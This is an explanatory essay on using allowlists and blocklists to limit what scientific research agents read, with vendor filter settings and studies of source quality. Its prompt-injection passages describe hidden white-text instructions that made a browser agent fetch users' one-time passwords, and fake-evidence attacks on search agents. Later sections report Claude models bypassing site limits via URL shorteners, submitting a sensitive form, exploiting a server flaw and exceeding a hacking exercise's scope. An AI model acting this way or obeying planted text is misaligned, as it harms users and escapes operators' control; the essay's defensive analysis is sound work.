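# Approved-source lists and open-web blocklists for scientific research agents

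## Two ways to limit what a research agent reads

A research agent is an AI model that answers questions by running its own searches and reading the documents it finds. A doctor might ask one how semaglutide treats diabetes and get a report with citations a few minutes later. The agent's operator (the company, laboratory or person running it) can limit which sources the agent reads in two basic ways. With an allowlist, the software lets the agent use only the listed sources, while with a blocklist it lets the agent use any source except those listed. Both lists usually consist of domains, the site names in web addresses, such as nih.gov.

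Operators limit what a research agent reads because the web contains text that would help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, a lot of unreliable science, and some pages that attackers have written to take control of AI systems. The web also contains the papers and datasets the agent needs to be useful. The choice between an approved-source list and a blocklist depends mostly on how much useful material an operator can do without and how much of the harmful material anyone can identify in advance.

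### The search-and-read loop

A language model without search answers from what it absorbed in training. The simplest way to give it more is to fetch a batch of documents once and hand them over with the question. Research agents go further. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Research*, a survey of such systems, describe an agent that breaks the question into subgoals, turns each subgoal into search queries, explores the web and then writes a report. The agent does not fix its queries at the start. In the survey's notation, the queries for a subgoal are

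Q_i = M(P, s_i, E)

where M is the model that writes queries, P is the plan, s_i is the current subgoal and E is the evidence gathered so far. E changes as the agent reads, so one page can determine what the agent looks for next.

OpenAI's developer documentation describes the same loop as a series of single actions. The model can search, open a page, or look for a passage within a page. Text from these actions enters the model's context, the working text it uses to generate its next step. The model then searches again or writes the answer. OpenAI caps the context for web search at 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and, by default, also caps how much result text a run of searches can return. According to the documentation, a model often consults more pages than it cites, so an uncited page can still influence the answer.

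A domain list acts early in this loop, before a page's text enters the agent's context. If the list excludes a good review article, the agent also misses the queries the article would have prompted and the papers it would have led to. Similarly, excluding a harmful page can keep the agent from reaching other harmful pages through it.

Search matters even when developers have removed dangerous knowledge from the model, because the agent can read what the model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text on dual-use biology (legitimate biology that someone could also use to cause harm) out of the training data for several 6.9-billion-parameter models. They then wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract in context. These models had substantially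 resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, even though such training is a far more laborious way to restore the knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues also raise the objection that a model adds little if a person could find the same information with a search. That seems right for a single lookup, but it is less convincing for an agent that runs dozens of searches and combines scattered findings, which is the work people build research agents to do.

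### Refusing by default

In practice, the lists differ in how they treat pages that nobody has listed, which make up most of the web. If the operator has never heard of a small university's repository, for example, the agent can open it under a blocklist but not under an allowlist. OpenAI's search tool applies no domain filter by default, so an operator who sets no list gives the agent access to the open web.

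Designers of computer security systems faced this choice long before research agents existed. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder list eight principles for protecting information on shared computers. One, which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is "fail-safe defaults": the system should refuse access unless someone has given permission. They give two main reasons. Nobody will think carefully about every object in a large system, so it is safer to refuse access to the ones people overlook. Mistakes are also easier to detect in a system based on permission. It tends to fail by refusing legitimate access, which people notice quickly, whereas a system based on exclusion tends to fail by allowing access it should have refused, which "may go unnoticed in normal use".

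The point about overlooked objects applies well to the web, where nobody has considered more than a small fraction of the pages, but the point about mistakes applies less well. A person who cannot open a file sees an error and complains. A domain filter can leave a paper out of search results, and the agent then answers from whatever remains. The reader may have no sign that a study is missing. Wrong refusals can therefore be about as hard to notice as wrong permissions, which weakens the case for refusing by default.

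Least privilege, another of the eight principles, has a similar problem. It limits a program to the access its job requires, but a research agent finds out what its job requires by reading. Saltzer and Schroeder thought all the principles served best as warnings, not absolute rules, and that a designer who breaks one should check whether the resulting trouble matters.

Forty years later the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) applied the same idea to software. Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015), in *Guide to Application Whitelisting*, use the older words "whitelist" and "blacklist", and add a "graylist" for items not yet known to be benign or malicious. Their guide covers which programs may run on a computer and excludes lists for network traffic, so it is only an analogy for web pages, but a useful one. They argue that a whitelist can stop unknown malware much better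 than conventional antivirus software, which blocks what it recognises and permits the rest.

They strongly recommend a whitelist for computers in high-risk settings, where security outweighs unrestricted functionality. They say it is more practical on centrally managed machines that run a consistent set of programs, and that it can need dedicated staff. One of their examples is a public kiosk that runs a web browser and almost nothing else. An agent that answers the same kind of question every day from the same few databases is a lot like the kiosk, but an agent that takes any scientific question is not, because it may need new sources for each one.

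### The comparison in sets

Let U be the set of pages that would help with a question, and let H be the set of pages that are hazardous by the operator's definition. Some pages belong to both, since published research can be useful and dangerous. Let A be the set of pages that an allowlist covers, and let B be the set that a blocklist covers.

| | Useful pages lost | Hazardous pages still within reach |
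|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | the part of U outside A | the part of H inside A |
| Blocklist | the part of U inside B | the part of H outside B |

The share of U that the agent can still reach is its coverage. The hazardous pages it can still reach are the residual hazard.

An allowlist is logically equivalent to a blocklist of every page not on it. Someone who had read and judged the whole web could write either list and get the same result. Nobody has done that, so some pages are on neither list. Assuming no page is on both, an operator who replaces the allowlist with the blocklist changes only the agent's access to these unlisted pages. The agent can then read the useful ones, but also the hazardous ones.

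Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose 1,000 pages bear on a question, of which 200 are useful and 20 are hazardous.

| Invented example | All pages | Useful | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the allowlist (A) | 300 | 150 | 4 |
| On the blocklist (B) | 50 | 2 | 10 |
| On neither (N) | 650 | 48 | 6 |

The allowlist covers 75% of the useful pages, excluding 50, and allows 4 hazardous ones. The blocklist covers 99% of the useful pages, excluding 2, but allows 10 hazardous ones.

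Which list is better depends on how the operator weighs hazardous pages against useful ones. Suppose leaving one hazardous page within reach is as bad as losing w useful pages. The total harm, measured in lost useful pages, is then 50 + 4w for the allowlist and 2 + 10w for the blocklist. These are equal when w is 8. If w is 3, the totals are 62 and 32, so the blocklist is better. If w is 20, they are 130 and 202, so the allowlist is better.

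The better choice can also change while w stays the same. In a young field, researchers may post most of their work on sites that no curator has approved. The allowlist might then cover 60 useful pages instead of 150, and N would hold 138 instead of 48. With w still at 20, the blocklist would be the better choice because its total is lower, at 202 against 220 for the allowlist. An operator could therefore be right to use an allowlist for one subject and a blocklist for another, even if they judge the hazards to be equally bad in both.

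Counting pages can be misleading because pages are often copies of one another. If ten sites carry the same dangerous protocol and the blocklist catches nine of them, the agent can still read the protocol. In the original example, if every hazardous page carried that one protocol, the allowlist would give up 48 useful pages and gain nothing, because the agent could still reach 4 copies. Copies of useful pages can reduce the loss, because a paper that the agent cannot read on a publisher's site may also be in a repository that it can read.

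### Three aims that need different lists

H has so far meant whatever the operator wants to keep out. People use source lists for three purposes but often talk as if one list could serve them all.

One purpose of limiting what a research agent reads is to keep out hazardous technical content, meaning text that would materially help someone cause serious harm. Another is to keep out poor evidence, such as weak studies, rumour and marketing. These aims can conflict. A careful, peer-reviewed account of how a pathogen spreads is excellent evidence, but its accuracy could make it dangerous. Poor evidence on the same subject, such as a confused forum post, would probably be of little help to someone planning an attack.

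The example lists in OpenAI's documentation show the difference. For a question about semaglutide, the sample code allows PubMed (a database of biomedical papers), ClinicalTrials.gov, the World Health Organization and two US health agencies, and it blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. These sensible choices appear to be about the quality of evidence, and they would be a weak barrier to hazardous content. PubMed collects abstracts of biology papers, the kind of text O'Brien and colleagues used to write their test questions, and reputable journals have published dual-use research.

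The remaining purpose is to keep out planted instructions. In prompt injection, an attacker hides text in a document so that an AI system reading it will follow the attacker's instructions. Vardanyan (2025), drawing on experience running a company that makes browser agents, argues in *Building Browser Agents* that models cannot reliably tell a user's commands from commands in a web page. Vardanyan cites a demonstration by the security team at the browser maker Brave, who hid instructions in a page using methods such as white text on a white background. When a user asked Perplexity's Comet browser to summarise the page, it followed the hidden instructions and took actions on other sites, including fetching one-time passwords from the user's email.

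Vardanyan proposes a strict allowlist enforced by ordinary code rather than by the model. This keeps the agent away from sites that an attacker controls. It also stops the agent from sending private data to them, a benefit unrelated to the quality of what the agent reads. Vardanyan suggests that a research agent might have access only to LinkedIn, public news sites and similar sites. That list could make sense as a defense against planted instructions, but it would be close to useless to a chemist who needs sound evidence about a reaction.

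A list of domains gives incomplete protection even against planted instructions. Vardanyan notes that attackers can also put commands in the dynamic content of trusted websites. A comment section would be one such place. Sedgewick and colleagues describe the same weakness in software, where approving a folder also approves any malicious file someone places in it.

The rate of exchange w probably also differs between the aims. One weak study among forty sources may do little damage, because the agent can compare it with the others. One page of planted instructions can do a lot of damage if the agent is logged in to the user's email, but much less if the agent can only read and has no private data to leak. An operator running a read-only agent might reasonably set w low for planted instructions and high for hazardous technical content, and could then find the blocklist better for one aim and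 the allowlist better for the other.

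## How domain settings work in search tools

An operator usually sets a domain list in the request its program sends to a model provider. The request contains the question, the model's name and the tools the model may use, and each web tool can have its own settings. OpenAI's search tool has one field for allowed domains and another for blocked domains. Anthropic's *Server tools*, a page in the Claude developer documentation, describes fields with the same names. However, the same entry can match different pages in different tools.

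### What an entry matches

Each entry is a domain without the "https://" prefix. At both companies, an entry also covers subdomains, so nih.gov covers pubmed.ncbi.nlm.nih.gov. Anthropic specifies that an entry for a subdomain covers only that subdomain, not the parent site or its other subdomains.

Some entries also include a path, the part of an address after the domain. In Anthropic's search tool, example.com/blog matches everything under that path. Anthropic's separate page-fetching tool, which opens a page at a given address, compares only domains, so an entry with a path never matches anything there.

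The effect of that rule depends on whether the list allows or blocks sites. Suppose an operator allows university.edu/vaccines, a university's vaccine database, in both tools. The agent can find the database's pages by searching but cannot open them, and someone will probably notice. Now suppose the operator blocks university.edu/forum in both tools. Search leaves out the forum, but the fetch tool ignores the entry and opens the forum's pages with no visible sign of a problem. The two mistakes fit the pattern that Saltzer and Schroeder described.

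Wildcard rules also differ between products. Anthropic's developer tools accept an asterisk in a path but return an error for one in a domain, such as *.example.com. The same entry is valid in the version of the Claude Desktop app that companies connect to a model provider of their choice. It matches a.example.com but not example.com itself, according to *Web search and web fetch*, Anthropic's guide to that version. An operator who uses both therefore can't simply copy a list from one to the other.

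### Two lists at once

OpenAI's documentation describes setting up to 100 allowed domains "or" up to 100 blocked ones, but its semaglutide example sets both in one request. The example blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia, which seems redundant because the allowlist already excludes them. Adding a blocklist is more useful for excluding part of an allowed site, such as a health agency's press-release subdomain. An operator who tries this should test which list takes precedence.

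According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a request that includes both a list of allowed domains and a list of blocked domains returns an error. To allow most but not all of a site, the operator therefore has to list the wanted subdomains one by one.

Lists can also be set at two levels, for a whole organisation and for a single request. According to Anthropic's 2025 documentation, a request could narrow the organisation's allowlist but not add domains to it. A request that included a domain outside the allowlist returned an error, which is better than silently dropping the domain because the person who wrote the request finds out. Anthropic's current pages still refer to organisation settings, but an operator should confirm the exact rule before relying on it.

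For example, a laboratory might allow nih.gov, who.int and cdc.gov for everyone. A vaccine project could restrict its own agent to who.int, but it would have to ask an administrator to add medrxiv.org, a server for medical preprints (papers posted before peer review). This is a sensible protection against hasty additions, though whoever first needs a missing source has to request it.

### How many entries fit

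Google has several search tools with different limits. Google Cloud's *Google Search tool* describes the one in CX Agent Studio, a product for building agents. An operator can exclude up to 2,000 domains and name up to 20 "preferred" ones. The tool restricts results to the preferred domains instead of ranking them higher, so they work as an allowlist. The operator can also name up to 20 pages for the tool to fetch. Exclusions override both other settings, and the named pages take precedence over the preferred domains.

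Another tool, described in Google Cloud's *EnterpriseWebSearch*, has a blocklist with a default limit of 2,000 domains but no field for an allowlist. It can also exclude sites whose suspected phishing risk is above a chosen level. Google's customers can instead use the search engine Exa, for which Google Cloud's *Grounding with Exa web search* gives a limit of 1,200 domains for either an allowlist or a blocklist.

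| Search tool | Most allowed domains | Most blocked domains |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI web search | 100 | 100 |
| Anthropic web search | No stated number | No stated number |
| Google Cloud, CX Agent Studio | 20 | 2,000 |
| Google Cloud, enterprise search | No allowlist | 2,000 by default |
| Google Cloud, Exa search | 1,200 | 1,200 |

Anthropic's search has a practical limit on the length of a domain list. It returns an error when a search request is too large, and Anthropic gives a long domain list as the typical cause.

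An allowlist of twenty entries can cover a lot of material because each entry admits a whole site. A single entry for PubMed admits the abstracts of tens of millions of papers. A blocklist entry also covers a whole site, but poor or hazardous material is spread across many sites, and the operator needs an entry for each one. A hundred entries would cover the main social networks and question-and-answer sites, plus some known problem sites. Two thousand might keep the best-known junk on one subject out of the results, but they still wouldn't cover the web thoroughly, because new sites appear every day.

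Allowlists can also exceed their limits. An agent that takes any scientific question would need publishers, preprint servers, data repositories and university sites, which would quickly exceed 20 entries. These caps apply to particular hosted tools, but an operator that runs its own search server can use a list of any length, if it has the staff to compile one.

### A list for vaccine research

Suppose a public health team wants an agent to answer questions about how long vaccine protection lasts. The team takes the five allowed domains from OpenAI's semaglutide example and enters them in Anthropic's search and page-fetching tools. Three belong to health agencies (www.cdc.gov, www.fda.gov and www.who.int), and two are research databases (clinicaltrials.gov and pubmed.ncbi.nlm.nih.gov).

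The team asks whether protection against hospital admission fades faster in people over 75. The agent finds the PubMed abstract of a relevant study (invented for this example) in *Vaccine*, an Elsevier journal. The abstract gives one figure for all adults, but the figures by age are in the full paper and in a spreadsheet the researchers put in Zenodo, a public repository.

| What the agent needs | Where it is | Can the agent open it? |
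|---|---|---|
| Abstract | pubmed.ncbi.nlm.nih.gov | Yes |
| Free full text in PubMed Central | pmc.ncbi.nlm.nih.gov | No, it is on a sibling subdomain |
| Publisher's version | www.sciencedirect.com | No |
| Permanent link to the paper | doi.org | No |
| Supplementary spreadsheet | zenodo.org | No |

The agent can read only the study's abstract. It may well answer with the figure for all adults and give a respectable citation for it. A blocklist of Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia would still let the agent open all five addresses and almost everything else on the web.

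Some of the gaps can be closed by dropping the "www." from an entry. Under Anthropic's matching rule, www.who.int does not match iris.who.int, where the World Health Organization keeps its publications, and www.cdc.gov does not match the document archive at stacks.cdc.gov.

To include PubMed Central, the team could replace the PubMed entry with its parent domain, ncbi.nlm.nih.gov. That would also admit GenBank, a public database of genetic sequences, including those of pathogens. A team worried about hazardous technical content would do better to add only the PubMed Central subdomain.

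A DOI is an identifier that stays the same when a publisher moves a paper, and a doi.org link redirects the reader to the paper's current location. Allowing doi.org alone is therefore not much use if the tool also checks the destination. Anthropic states that the page-fetching tool in Claude Desktop checks every redirect target against the app's list of allowed hosts before sending the request. In *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025), a developer found that Anthropic's programming agent worked slightly differently. It followed redirects within a site automatically, but for a redirect to another site it received only the new address and had to make a second call.

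A DOI link to an Elsevier paper can pass through doi.org and linkinghub.elsevier.com before reaching sciencedirect.com, so one DOI may need three entries in the domain list. The agent may still hit a paywall, because allowing a domain does not provide a subscription.

Adding zenodo.org to the approved list would allow every file on a repository where any researcher can upload, and the team could not limit the entry to one path because page fetching ignores paths. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the tool reads only text and PDF files, so if the spreadsheet is an Excel workbook, the agent could not read it even with the domain allowed. Someone on the team would have to download it and give the agent the numbers.

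To reduce the risk of leaking private data, Anthropic also limits the agent to fetching pages whose addresses have already appeared in the conversation, such as in a user's message or an earlier search result. If the agent has seen only a plain DOI number, it can't build a link from the number and open it. In that case, pasting in the link to the full paper may help more than adding another entry to the list.

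A length limit can also cut off part of a permitted paper. Anthropic estimates that a 500-kilobyte PDF of a research paper uses about 125,000 tokens. The sample settings cap fetched content at 100,000 tokens, which would remove roughly the last fifth of such a paper, which often contains detailed tables.

With these changes, the list has ten entries and covers one publisher and one repository. Most other publishers would need at least one entry each. The team would soon reach the 20-entry limit in Google's CX Agent Studio but would remain well below the limit in OpenAI's tool.

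### Which tools a list covers

A domain list is a setting on a particular tool, and a research agent often has several. Anthropic's *Tools* describes the built-in tools for agents that run on the company's servers. These include search, page fetching and a shell for running commands, all on by default. The search and page-fetching tools have separate domain lists.

Suppose an operator restricts the search tool to PubMed but sets no list for the page-fetching tool. The agent finds a PubMed page, opens it and sees a link to an unlisted site. It can then open that link, because the address has appeared in the conversation and the page-fetching tool has no list to block it. An operator who wants to limit what the agent reads needs to fill in both lists, and should also check which sites the shell can reach, or turn the shell off if the agent doesn't need it.

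In Claude Desktop, one list of allowed hosts covers both page fetching and shell commands, but Anthropic notes that it does not apply to web search. By default the agent can reach only the model provider, so attempts to fetch other pages fail until the operator adds hosts. Search results from unlisted sites still enter the agent's context, which an operator who sees those fetches fail could easily overlook. If the company uses its own search server, the app accepts up to ten results per search with 600 characters of text from each, for a total of up to 6,000 characters, which is enough for several abstracts.

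Cassidy, which sells AI agents to businesses, has a network control that applies only to the sessions in which its agents run code and create files. The table shows what each of these settings covers.

| Setting | Search | Page fetching | Code or shell commands | Connected databases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain list on Anthropic's search tool | Yes | No | No | No |
| Domain list on Anthropic's page-fetching tool | No | Yes | No | No |
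| Allowed hosts in Anthropic's desktop app | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cassidy's network control | No | No | Yes | No |

The last column matters for scientific work because a laboratory may connect its agent to its own collection of papers or to a commercial database, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking models to outside tools and data. Even with both web tools off and no allowed hosts in Claude Desktop, the agent can call any MCP server the company has connected, so the operator has to decide separately what each database may return.

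Results from connected databases can also contain web links. A newer setting in Anthropic's page-fetching tool stops the agent from opening an address that has appeared only in the results of tools run by the operator's own code. As a precaution against prompt injection, OpenAI recommends going further and putting public web searches and private database lookups in separate requests.

### Software between the operator and the search engine

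Many companies send their requests through a gateway, a server between their applications and the model provider. Some gateways pass the search tool on to the provider, while others run the search themselves. Anthropic cites the LiteLLM proxy as an example of a gateway that can intercept the model's search request and send it to a search engine of the company's choice. The provider then never runs the search, so the operator should check that the gateway applies the domain list.

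When a company connects Claude Desktop to its own search server, the app sends the server the search terms but no domain list. Any restriction has to be in the server itself, so the company only needs to check there.

Software libraries can also remove domain settings. Posit's chatlas library lets programmers use models from several companies through the same commands. Its documentation lists support for allowed domains with OpenAI and Claude, and for blocked domains with Claude and Google. OpenAI's own tool accepts both settings, so a programmer who needs an OpenAI blocklist may have to bypass the library.

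Support for domain filters can also depend on the version of the search tool. OpenAI's filters work with the current search tool in its Responses API, which OpenAI recommends for new projects, but not with the older preview tool or the search models in its Chat Completions API. A team that keeps an older integration could therefore be unable to apply its domain list.

Providers may add their own blocklists. In coding sessions, Anthropic's desktop app checks with the company's servers whether a domain is on Anthropic's blocklist before it fetches a page. If the lookup fails, the app does not fetch the page, an example of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. An administrator can turn the check off. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* suggests that the list probably covers malicious sites and may take copyright into account, but reports that the exact rules are unclear. A site on an operator's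 allowlist could therefore still be unavailable without a clear reason.

### Testing the settings

When a search has no matching results, Anthropic's search tool returns an empty list and no error. When the agent tries to open a forbidden page, however, the page-fetching tool returns an error that names the domain rules as a possible cause. Silent loss of papers is therefore mainly a problem with search. An operator who keeps the page-fetching errors has a record of the sources the agent tried and failed to open.

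The operator can also use a short program to compare the addresses the model consulted with the domain list. OpenAI's tool can return all of these addresses, including those the model did not cite. An empty record may mean that the model never searched, since search is optional by default. If the model answers from its training instead, the domain list has no effect on the answer. OpenAI has a setting that requires a search.

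Such a comparison turned up a possible fault in 2026. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a developer reported that blocked domains appeared among the consulted sources in 13 of 213 test cases. The number varied from 5 to 65 between runs. Another participant could not reproduce the problem, and the developer did not see it again in two or three more runs of the same tests. No one in the thread established a cause. The report is weak evidence that OpenAI's blocklist is unreliable, but it is a good reason to run more than a handful of tests.

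At a rate of 13 in 213 (about 6%), and assuming independent failures, an operator who tried 20 questions would have a 28% chance of seeing no blocked site. With 50 questions, the chance falls to about 4%. The test should use the same model, gateway and tools as the agent's real work, and should cover harmless pages that the list should refuse as well as papers that it should allow.

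## The case for approved sources only

An allowlist blocks unlisted sites by default, so it keeps out a new harmful site before anyone has identified it. Supporters also argue that approved publishers have editors and correct their mistakes, that people can trace an answer back to a known collection, and that strangers have fewer places to plant text for the agent to read. They accept some lost coverage in return.

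### New sites and known publishers

With a blocklist, someone has to notice a harmful site, judge it and add it, and the agent can read the site in the meantime. Suppose eight harmful sites on a subject appear each month and staff take half a month on average to block each one. The agent can then reach about four harmful sites at any time. If staff work twice as fast, the number falls to two. An allowlist blocks all eight from the start.

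This advantage is largest against someone trying to get around the list. They can move a blocked site to a new domain in minutes, but getting a paper into a medical journal usually takes months.

A journal names each paper's authors, has an editor who receives complaints, and has a procedure for correcting or retracting papers. An anonymous web page may have no editor or correction procedure, and its owner can rewrite it after the agent has cited it. Journals still publish bad papers, but readers have a better chance of finding out that a paper is bad.

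An operator can also inspect a known collection before using it. If a reviewer reads 300 documents chosen at random and finds no serious faults, the operator can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the documents have such faults. Nobody can randomly sample the whole web, because nobody has a complete list of its pages. Sampling is much less useful for rare hazards, because 1% of a collection of 45 million papers is 450,000 papers, and even one dangerous protocol might be unacceptable.

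### OpenEvidence and its publishers

OpenEvidence, a medical search engine for doctors, has built its collection partly through agreements with publishers. OpenEvidence (2025) announced that it would receive everything the *New England Journal of Medicine* and four related publications had published since 1990. It later added the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews and more than 400 Wiley journals and textbooks, according to HIT Consultant (2026). For cancer, it has treatment guidelines from two professional bodies and Memorial Sloan Kettering's expert interpretations of genetic changes in tumours, as described in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*.

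The journal's publisher, David Sampson, justified the agreement by saying that trusted evidence should inform clinical decisions. HIT Consultant describes a broader philosophy, "Gold In, Gold Out", according to which general-purpose models make things up because their developers trained them on the open internet. This is a weaker argument for an allowlist, because an allowlist controls what an agent reads while answering, not what the model learned in training. Models also invent references for reasons unrelated to bad websites. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o made up 78% to 90% of its citations when asked to cite recent literature. Giving a model real documents to cite should help, but an open-web search can also provide them.

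The licensing agreements also provide access to paywalled articles, where an approved collection can have better coverage than the open web. However, an operator could connect the same collection to an agent that also browses freely, so this is a better argument for buying licences than for excluding all other sources.

Whether people can trace answers also depends on who has access. UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* quotes Michelle Kraft, who objects that she cannot assess the system's sources because it requires an NPI, an identification number for US health care providers. A doctor with an account can follow a citation to a paper, but Kraft complains that specialists in evaluating medical information cannot use the system.

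### How OpenScholar finds its evidence

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and its partners built OpenScholar, a system that answers questions from scientific papers, and released its whole collection for anyone to inspect. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) explains that general-purpose systems often cite irrelevant work or invent sources when a scientist asks for evidence.

The collection contains 45 million open-access papers published up to October 2024. Asai and colleagues split the text of each paper into 250-word passages, 234 million in total, and attached the paper's title to each one. A model converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system converts each question in the same way and retrieves the 100 passages whose numbers are closest to the question's.

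OpenScholar also runs two live searches. In the first, a language model turns the question into keywords for Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and the system takes abstracts from the ten most-cited papers for each keyword. The second uses a web search engine and takes ten results, only from academic sites such as PubMed. OpenScholar uses the full text of open-access papers and the abstracts of the rest.

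By this stage the system may have a thousand passages. Another model scores each one for relevance to the question. OpenScholar keeps at most three passages per paper and favours papers with more citations, which probably puts new work at a disadvantage even when it is in the collection.

The language model then drafts an answer from the best passages and writes up to three comments on its draft. If a comment identifies missing material, the model can search again before revising. Finally, it checks for missing citations and adds them. This last step makes the answers slightly less traceable, because the model may not have drawn a sentence from the passage it later cites as support.

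OpenScholar combines a fixed collection with live search confined to approved sites, which have different strengths. With a fixed collection, the operator holds a copy of every document, so nobody outside can change the text, and a researcher can put the same question to the same documents a year later. But the copy goes out of date. A copy from October 2024 would carry no warning about a paper retracted in 2025.

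A live search of approved sites can find retraction notices and papers from last week. However, the contents of those sites can change without the operator knowing, and the agent has to contact outside servers to read them. People often use "allowlist" for both this arrangement and a fixed collection of documents, but only the fixed collection lets an operator know exactly what the agent can read.

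OpenScholar's answers scored 6.1% higher on correctness than GPT-4o's and 5.5% higher than those of PaperQA2, another tool for synthesising scientific papers, according to Nature Asia's Japanese-language press release *コンピューターサイエンス:人工知能を活用した科学文献のレビューの改善* (2026). In the 2024 preprint, 16 scientists compared OpenScholar's answers with ones that experts had spent about an hour writing. They preferred OpenScholar's answers 51% of the time when it ran on a small model and 70% when it ran on GPT-4o. They preferred the answers of GPT-4o on its own just under a third of the time.

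These results show that a system can write good answers from approved sources, but not that restricting the sources made the answers good. OpenScholar also has specially trained search models and a revision step, which may have improved the answers. The comparison between GPT-4o with and without OpenScholar mainly tests whether a model does better with a library of papers than without one. It doesn't test whether the model would do worse if it could also search the rest of the web.

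### Source quality and accuracy

The case for approved publishers assumes that an agent gives better answers when it reads better sources. A large test on health questions gives this assumption little support.

For *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and scored the pages cited in each AI Overview, the summary that Google's Gemini model writes above the search results. They used two established checklists, the JAMA criteria and HONcode. The JAMA criteria cover whether a page identifies its authors, discloses conflicts of interest, gives references and shows its dates. The two items they used from HONcode cover whether a qualified person or a public or academic institution backed the page, and whether the page supported a patient's relationship with a doctor instead of trying to replace it.

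GPT-4.1 then graded the overviews against rubrics that physicians wrote for each question. Physicians did not grade the overviews, but on a sample of 3,000 physician-graded examples, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more than they agreed with one another.

Source quality was almost unrelated to answer quality. Its correlation with accuracy and completeness was −0.05 when measured by the JAMA criteria and 0.10 when measured by HONcode. Overviews with no citations earned 40.4% of the available points, while those with citations earned 39.2%.

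If this held for research agents, an operator would gain very little accuracy by replacing commercial health sites with government ones. It may not, because the overviews do not seem to have relied much on their sources. Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that cited them. They suggest that Gemini may have answered mostly from its training, or written the answer first and looked for citations afterwards. In either case, better sources would have been unlikely to improve the answer.

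The checklists are also only a rough measure of quality, because neither covers the research itself. A health blog can name its author, date every post and still be wrong. An operator choosing an allowlist would presumably look at the research.

A stronger objection to allowlists is that 89% of the accuracy points the overviews lost were for omissions and only 11% were for false statements. Restricting an agent's sources might prevent some false statements, but it can't add missing material and could easily cause more omissions. Some errors matter much more than others, however. Where physicians had named specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claims to avoid, 22.2% of the overviews made at least one of them. A hospital might accept less complete answers if an allowlist reduced that percentage.

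The argument that better sources produce better answers assumes that the agent bases its answers on what it reads. An operator can test both assumptions by giving the same agent the same questions with the allowlist on and off, and having experts grade the answers blind. Until someone runs this test on a particular agent, its operator has better reason to expect an allowlist to keep out unapproved sources than to make the answers more accurate.

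### Planted text

A stronger reason to use an allowlist is that it keeps strangers' text away from the agent, which reduces the number of attacks the agent meets. Writing about browser agents, Vardanyan argues that defenses based on detecting attacks usually lower their success rate without eliminating them, and that even a 1% failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to a user's bank and email. If each attack independently had a 1% chance of success, an agent that met 100 of them would have a 63% chance of falling for at least one.

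*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured how often fake search results led models to recommend the product or service they promoted. Each of 13 models answered 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They answered every question once with ordinary search results and six times with fake material among the top results. The attacks' success rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

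Hidden instructions had an average success rate of only 0.3%. False evidence worked much more often, averaging 37.2% when the fake results included an apparently authoritative source, a review citing it and a forum post citing both. Training models to ignore instructions in web pages therefore leaves a large problem unsolved, because a fake study doesn't contain any instructions.

An allowlist should work well against this sort of attack. A model can mistake a professional-looking page for the work of a real institute, but software that checks the page's domain against a list is unaffected by the page's appearance. Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker did not control well-established sites such as government and university domains. Under that assumption, a list containing only such sites would have excluded every fake page, though they did not test an allowlist.

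They also assumed that the attacker had already got a page into the search results, so the real-world rate for an average question should be lower. One model resisted every attack while searching the open web, so an operator worried about fake evidence might gain as much from choosing a different model as from restricting sources.

### Agents that act on websites

An agent with a browser or a shell can act on websites as well as read them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Claude also worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and a research agent looking for a dataset could easily encounter similar restrictions. Some cases involved US government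 websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

Even so, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. According to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026), the decision applies to all of Anthropic's evaluations until the company can guarantee control of its agents.

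A test by the UK AI Security Institute had more serious results. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of a hacking exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, with Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. The institute no longer provides that access by default in its cyber tests. Because the model was asked to break into a network, the test is a poor guide to how often an agent reviewing papers would misbehave, but it shows how much harm open access can allow when something goes wrong.

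An allowlist reduces the number of sites on which an agent can act and can close some ways around the rules. Anthropic found that Claude had used URL shorteners, which give a page a second, shorter address, to get around limits in its fetch tool. A shortener could lead the agent to a page on a blocklist if the tool checked only the short address. With an allowlist, the tool would refuse the shortener itself unless someone had approved it.

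However, an allowlist does not stop an agent from misusing an approved site. Government health agencies are among the first sources a medical team would approve, and many have online forms for reporting side effects or disease outbreaks. An operator can address this by giving the agent read-only tools or by using a fixed collection, which has no live website for the agent to act on. Anthropic's decision to cut live access altogether therefore supports a fixed collection more than a list of approved domains.

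## The case for the open web with listed exclusions

Most people who run a research agent want it to find things they didn't know existed. An approved-source list makes that harder, because someone has to know about a source to approve it. Supporters of a blocklist argue that useful science is spread across far more sites than anyone could approve, that nobody can predict which sites will be useful for a new question, and that harmful sites are few by comparison. They rely on other safeguards to handle harmful material the blocklist misses.

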